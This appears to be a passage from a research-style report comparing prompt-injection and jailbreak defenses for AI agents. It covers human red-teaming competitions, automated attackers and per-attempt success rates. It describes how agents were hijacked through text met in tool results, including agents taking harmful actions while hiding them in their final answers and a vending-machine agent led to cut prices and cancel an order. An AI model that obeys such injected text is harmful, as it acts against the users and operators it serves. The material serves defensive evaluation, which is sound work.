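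When Anthropic's filter against misuse for hacking blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Customers use this combined system. In the stronger test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack on the Fable 5.1 system came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered led to a successful injection. That doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, since the filter determined which requests reached it.

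Attack success depends on the setting as well as the model. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through its graphical interface, Shade broke only 2 of 14 scenarios, with or without probes. Claude Opus 4.6 had shown the reverse pattern in February. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attack attempts in a coding environment failed, while in a graphical interface the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

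Anthropic's best result was in a web browser, where no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in any of 110 scenarios with the strongest safeguards on. Those safeguards combine the probes with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. But red-teamers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody revised them to get past the new safeguards. Like the near-zero rates in the original defense papers, the result therefore doesn't show how well the defense would hold up against attacks designed to beat it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

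OpenAI's figures are lower but harder to interpret. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct injections written by GPT-Red, the company's attacking model. Indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. Since OpenAI uses GPT-Red or its predecessors to train its models, the first figure mainly measures resistance to a kind of attacker used in training. OpenAI reports that the later GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and says it checked this with new rounds of attacks from its latest red-teaming models.

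Outside researchers have found the same gap between static and adaptive tests for jailbreaks. AI4I (2026), a research institute, attacked Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with fixed templates that disguise harmful requests. No more than 0.2% of the roughly 50,000 attempts against each model succeeded. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, and it usually needed only one or two rewrites.

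## Human red-teaming competitions as a test of defenses

For the 2025 paper, Ilie and Sander Schulhoff organized an online competition in which people attacked eight of the twelve defenses. Nasr and colleagues argue that people are still the best source of attacks suited to a particular defense, although they are expensive and vary in skill. Their evidence is this competition and several earlier ones, including one that Schulhoff ran in 2023.

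### HackAPrompt and HackAPrompt 2.0

The first HackAPrompt drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries, who competed for $37,500 in prizes and wrote about 600,000 prompts against three models. The organizers followed the best practice of the time when they wrote the ten challenges, and believed the challenges were robust. Contestants beat nine of them within a few days. Nobody beat the tenth, which accepted only emojis and may have no solution. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* describes the results, but Ilie did not co-write it.

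The 2023 results also show how much a success rate depends on which prompts the organizers count. Contestants could try out prompts in a practice area before entering them for points. The success rate was 7.7% for the 560,161 practice prompts and 83.2% for the 41,596 prompts entered for points.

In January 2025, Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 2.0* promised five tracks, $100,000 in prizes and two months of competition. It described three of the tracks, which covered well-known harms for beginners, agents that use tools, and speculative future attacks. When the competition opened, Yanni's *NEW: HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI* announced two tracks instead, with OpenAI as sponsor and just over $100,000 in prizes. One offered $50,000 for jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The other, "Agents and More", was due to open in June with $60,000. The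 organizers later raised the weapons pool to $65,000 and extended that track to June 19, according to Learn Prompting's *4 New CBRNE Challenges + a $65,000 Prize Pool*. An update by Schulhoff in *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0* gives a much larger figure of $500,000, but Yanni's launch announcement is the better guide to what was on offer.

HackAPrompt has released two datasets on Hugging Face. One contains the 2023 prompts. The other, called Pliny, has about 16,900 entries. It was last updated in July 2025, which suggests that it comes from HackAPrompt 2.0. Neither dataset has a label connecting it to the competition in the 2025 paper.

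Ilie belongs to the HackAPrompt team, but the announcements of HackAPrompt 2.0 do not name him, and his role in it is unknown. It is also unclear whether the paper's competition was part of 2.0. Both competitions paid for the shortest successful prompt and let a rival take the money with a shorter one, and the paper's challenges would have fit well in 2.0's agents track. But the paper doesn't mention 2.0, and its $20,000 in prizes doesn't match any of the announced prize pools.

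### How the paper's competition worked

More than 500 people took part in the paper's competition, which had 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. In each challenge, contestants wrote text that the agent would come across while using its tools. They knew the user's task and the attacker's goal, and they could watch the agent reason and act, then revise the text and try again.

The organizers hid the names of the models and did not tell contestants which defenses were present, or whether there were any, so contestants had to adapt to the agent's behavior. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers details of every defense, so in this respect their own competition was an easier test for the defenses than the one they recommend. Contestants still produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

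A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it used. The shortest successful entry on each challenge also won $200, and the overall winner received $8,000. Because these rules rewarded short entries, contestants kept sending shorter versions after beating a challenge, which makes the number of submissions a poor measure of difficulty.

AgentDojo's code scored the entries. To earn points, an attack had to achieve the attacker's goal while the agent completed the user's task. The paper's main results, like the automated tests, count an attack as successful if it achieved the attacker's goal, whether or not the agent completed the user's task. The code sometimes made mistakes, and human judges ruled on entries that contestants appealed. Contestants had a reason to appeal when an attack was wrongly rejected but no reason to report one that was wrongly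 accepted, so any remaining errors probably favor the attackers.

### People against the search program

Contestants and the automated search attacked 29 of the same scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 of them (69%), using up to 800 queries per scenario. A developer who had run only the search would have missed the vulnerabilities in the other nine. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testers cannot yet rely on automated methods alone.

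The comparison provides only limited evidence about whether people are better attackers than programs. The authors counted a scenario as a human success if anyone succeeded, and as many as several hundred people tried each one. The automated search had a single run. Its results vary a lot between runs, so the authors expect that extra runs would have helped it considerably. For example, if the search had a 20% chance of success in a hard scenario, ten independent runs would have an 89% chance of at least one success. A crowd has the same advantage because many people try and only one has to succeed.

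The authors also report that people needed fewer queries than the search. But they seem to have applied the query limit to each contestant separately, so the crowd as a whole may have used far more.

Results for individuals give a fairer comparison. Three contestants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Contestants did not put equal effort into each scenario, while the search had access to the confidence scores of the filters it attacked, which contestants did not. On this evidence, one skilled person and the 2025 search program were roughly equal.

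Learn Prompting sells red-teaming courses, so the organizers had a reason to show that human skill matters. But the paper reports the individual results and most of the caveats that weaken the case for human superiority.

### Success rates per submission

For five defenses, the paper gives the share of submissions that succeeded with and without the defense on the same task. These are some of the results:

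| Defense | Model | Success per submission, no defense | Success per submission, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| MELON | GPT-5, low reasoning | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Grok 4 | 14.3% | 7.8% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking | 12.8% | 32.5% |

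Across all 30 combinations of defense and model, the success rate was higher with the defense in 17 and lower in 10. This is probably because the two sets of submissions came from different people, or from the same people at different stages of learning, rather than because the defenses helped the attackers. For example, someone who had found a working attack on the undefended version could send it to the defended one, and then send shorter versions to compete for the prize. The paper doesn't report how many submissions or contestants each rate is based on, so readers can't check this explanation. The higher rate with PromptGuard is therefore no reason to think that it made the model easier to attack.

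MELON seems more likely to have had a real effect. The success rate fell on five of the six models, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking it fell by a factor of almost 30. But the rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because contestants faced each defense on only one task, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. With no defense, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 2.7% on one task to 28.8% on another.

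A low success rate per submission can still mean a high risk. If each attempt has the same probability $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent, then the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the probability $p$ that an attempt succeeds is 0.004. The probability that 500 attempts all fail is $0.996^{500}$, or about 0.13, so an attacker has about an 87% chance of at least one success. Without MELON, 17 attempts would give the same chance. That difference is much more useful to a company that can block an attacker after 20 failures than to one that can't tell who is sending the attacks.

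The assumption of independence is doubtful because attackers differ in skill. Suppose one attacker in 25 has a method that works 10% of the time, and the others have nothing that works. The average success rate is still 0.4%. If 500 randomly chosen attackers try once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 87%. But if one randomly chosen attacker tries 500 times, the chance is only about 4%, because only one attacker in 25 has a working method. Learning has the opposite effect, since an attacker who studies each failure may become more likely to succeed. The formula is therefore better suited to a large group of attackers than to one persistent attacker.

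The published results also contain two discrepancies. The authors write that contestants beat every challenge, but they list a success rate of 0.0% for MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro without thinking and for Protect AI on two versions of GPT-5. Rounding may explain this, since one success in more than 2,000 submissions would appear as 0.0%. Or a challenge may have included several models, and contestants had to beat only one.

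The paper also lists human tests for eight defenses but gives separate rates for only five, leaving out Meta SecAlign, PIGuard and Model Armor. PIGuard's omission matters most because it had resisted the automated search better than the other filters.

### Evidence from other competitions

Gray Swan ran a competition on indirect prompt injection with 464 participants, 41 scenarios and $40,000 in prizes. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. Contestants broke every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

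The competition mainly tested the models' own resistance, with few added defenses. Its comparisons between models are more reliable than the 2025 paper's comparisons with and without a defense, because the organizers hid the models' names, shuffled their order for each participant, and had between 130 and 160 attackers for most models. The differences between models are large enough to matter in practice. If attempts are independent, an attacker with an 8.5% success rate per attempt has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. At a 0.5% success rate, reaching the same chance would take about 177 tries.

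These rates also depend on what the organizers counted. Contestants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions. Comparing the 12.8% figure with another competition's rate per attempt would make these models seem much weaker than they were.

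Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition. This gives some support for using a single average rate to describe a crowd, but not an individual, because a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasizes that models differed sharply and that more capable models were not uniformly harder to attack. Attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Testers who want reusable attacks should therefore have people attack the most resistant models.

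Earlier competitions had similar results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, of which more than 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* describes a competition in which teams built defenses to protect a secret and then attacked one another's. They bypassed every defense at least once. This design tests defenses more directly than a competition between models does, and it gives their builders a reason to make them strong.

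But crowds sometimes fail. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6 with a short defensive prompt. If the attempts were independent and each had a 0.05% chance of success, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one leak, so the true success rate was probably lower than that.

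That result is good evidence that the model resists casual attackers. But people made only three attempts each on average, so they had little chance to learn from failure. In the tests that VentureBeat reported, an attacker with 200 attempts usually broke the same model when it was using a graphical interface.

### Whether automated attackers have caught up

Automated attackers have improved greatly since the 2025 paper. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, removed the human-written attacks, and had OpenAI's models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants even without trying its attacks on the target first. GPT-Red, which could test and revise its attacks, did far better. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

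Wallace and colleagues compare average success rates, whereas the 2025 result, in which people succeeded in every scenario and the search in 69%, gave the whole crowd credit for its best member's success. The apparent reversal therefore doesn't compare like with like. GPT-Red had also trained against a range of OpenAI's earlier models, experience that most contestants lacked. The comparison is strong evidence that GPT-Red is better than the average competition entry, but it doesn't show how GPT-Red would compare with the best human attackers, or with several hundred people whose successes count together. Wallace and colleagues also caution that GPT-Red is not better in every respect, because people may think of new scenarios or kinds of attack.

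GPT-Red can also work outside a benchmark. OpenAI set it against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three goals the researchers had given it. It got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item, to order a new one and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

Like other static tests, saved human attacks go out of date. None of the attacks saved from the Gray Swan competition worked on GPT-5.6, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios and still succeeded just under 4% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold new competitions regularly to keep the attacks current.

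Automated attackers produce many more attacks, but these may be less varied than their number suggests. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may repeat the same attack. In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against only one defending model often settled on a narrow set of methods, so they trained GPT-Red against many models.

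Researchers also tend to give people and programs different assignments. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the two sets of instructions. Those for people are usually longer, focus on a particular field and draw on the participants' expertise. Those for automated agents usually target harm in general but cover a wider range of systems. A contest that gives both the same scenarios leaves out much of what an expert could add, such as knowing which mistakes would be dangerous in a hospital or a bank.

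Many attackers combine both approaches. Some of the leading teams in the 2023 HackAPrompt competition wrote software to test prompts in bulk and help shorten them. Researchers can also combine the approaches when they test a defense. *Render Before Reading* (2026) used seven paid experts alongside automated attackers to test a defense that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. The experts spent 144 hours in total, at a cost of about $20,000, and submitted 2,894 attack strategies. Of these, 386 worked against at least one model, with the text either as an image or in its ordinary form. That is about $52 per successful strategy, and the total cost was about the same as the prize money in the 2025 paper's competition.
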